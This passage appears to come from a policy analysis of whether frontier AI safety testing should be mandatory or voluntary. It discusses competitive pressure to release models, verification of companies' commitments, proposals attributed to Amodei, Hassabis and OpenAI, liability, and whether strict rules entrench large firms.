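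The last argument against mandatory testing is that the government may lack the expertise to do it well. The US government's testing centre has a small budget and unsettled leadership, and Khan expects that a credible government evaluator would have to hire people from the companies it would test. Bad mandatory tests could delay safe products or give dangerous ones official approval. A voluntary system needs the same experts, and its poor tests can also create false confidence, but they cannot block a product. This is a good reason to introduce mandatory testing gradually, starting with the risks that evaluators understand best.

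Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks the Joint Commitment could lead to a standard for self-regulation. Such a standard would be easier to defend if it stated what each company must do after a serious finding.

### The case for mandatory testing

The main argument for mandatory testing is that competition pushes developers to release early. Suppose a four-week delay would cost a developer $400 million in lost sales if it waited alone, but $50 million if its rivals waited too. Each developer might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one, so all of them would launch early even though they would prefer to all wait. A law that applied to every developer would solve this problem.

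Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, because a company known for responsible practices attracts better employees and rivals copy those practices to keep up. He tells recruits to let the companies they rejected know which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He also calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real". Competition for employees may spread practices that require little sacrifice, but Amodei's account is the main evidence for this, and several developers have weakened their promises to pause.

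Financial markets offer some evidence that waiting is less costly than developers fear. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay. This shows that a company can disclose a delay without an immediate collapse in its value, but one day's trading proves little beyond that, since shares can rise for many reasons and Anthropic still had other models to sell.

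The harder objection is that a national law does not slow foreign competitors. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants stricter export controls to protect that lead. A few weeks of testing would use up little of the lead, but repeated delays of several months could use up all of it.

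Another argument is that voluntary systems miss companies that refuse to join. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even one company can endanger the public by abandoning its commitments. His argument is persuasive for severe risks, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. A national law would cover every company that sells a model in that country, but it could do much less about weights already published abroad.

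Hassabis would apply his tests to open and closed models from any country. The tests would be voluntary at first, and he suggested that they could later become mandatory. Starting with voluntary tests is sensible if the proposal also specifies what would trigger the change, such as a leading developer refusing to take part. Without a trigger, the voluntary stage could easily become permanent.

The third argument is that outsiders cannot verify most promises, because the public record of compliance rarely shows whether a bad finding changed a release. A law could give inspectors access to internal records. But legally required documents can be unhelpful too. Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan, the developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to redact. She suggests giving a regulator the complete version in confidence and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions.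 With those additions, a mandatory system would be much easier to verify than a voluntary one.

### Amodei's principles and the fear of entrenchment

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 goes further than Hassabis's. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out the mandatory tests. The government could block training or release if a model crossed a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

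InfoCom adds that federal rules would be a minimum, so states could set stricter ones, and that companies would remain liable in civil court for harm they caused, even if they had met every requirement. This liability would give a developer a reason to act on a finding that the official test had missed. OpenAI's plan also rejects a blanket exemption from liability, but Khan notes that the plan does not define the standard of care a court should apply.

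Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. A ban would avoid disputes over release conditions for such systems, but it would also give up their benefits and require a workable definition of what it prohibits.

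The opposite objection is that strict rules protect large companies from competition. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue but 20% at one with $100 million. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to build frontier models. The leading companies could also influence the tests, because they have much of the expertise and data needed to design them.

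Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Exemptions based on revenue can miss dangerous models built by small companies. It would be better to base the duty to test on the model's capabilities and the fee on the company's revenue. A public body should also have the final say over the tests, as Khan recommends.

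Voluntary systems can favour large companies too. Under the June executive order, the government and developers together choose the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. Ropes & Gray warn that this could give some companies a competitive advantage. A small company may find it easier to challenge a published rule than a private decision about who counts as trusted.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and he has resisted calls to slow AI development. But in a poll cited by CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

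If Congress does act, it should leave SB 53 and similar state laws in force at least until a federal evaluator has the staff, methods and legal powers to do its job. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, but Khan warns that Congress could cancel those laws years before the federal tests are ready.
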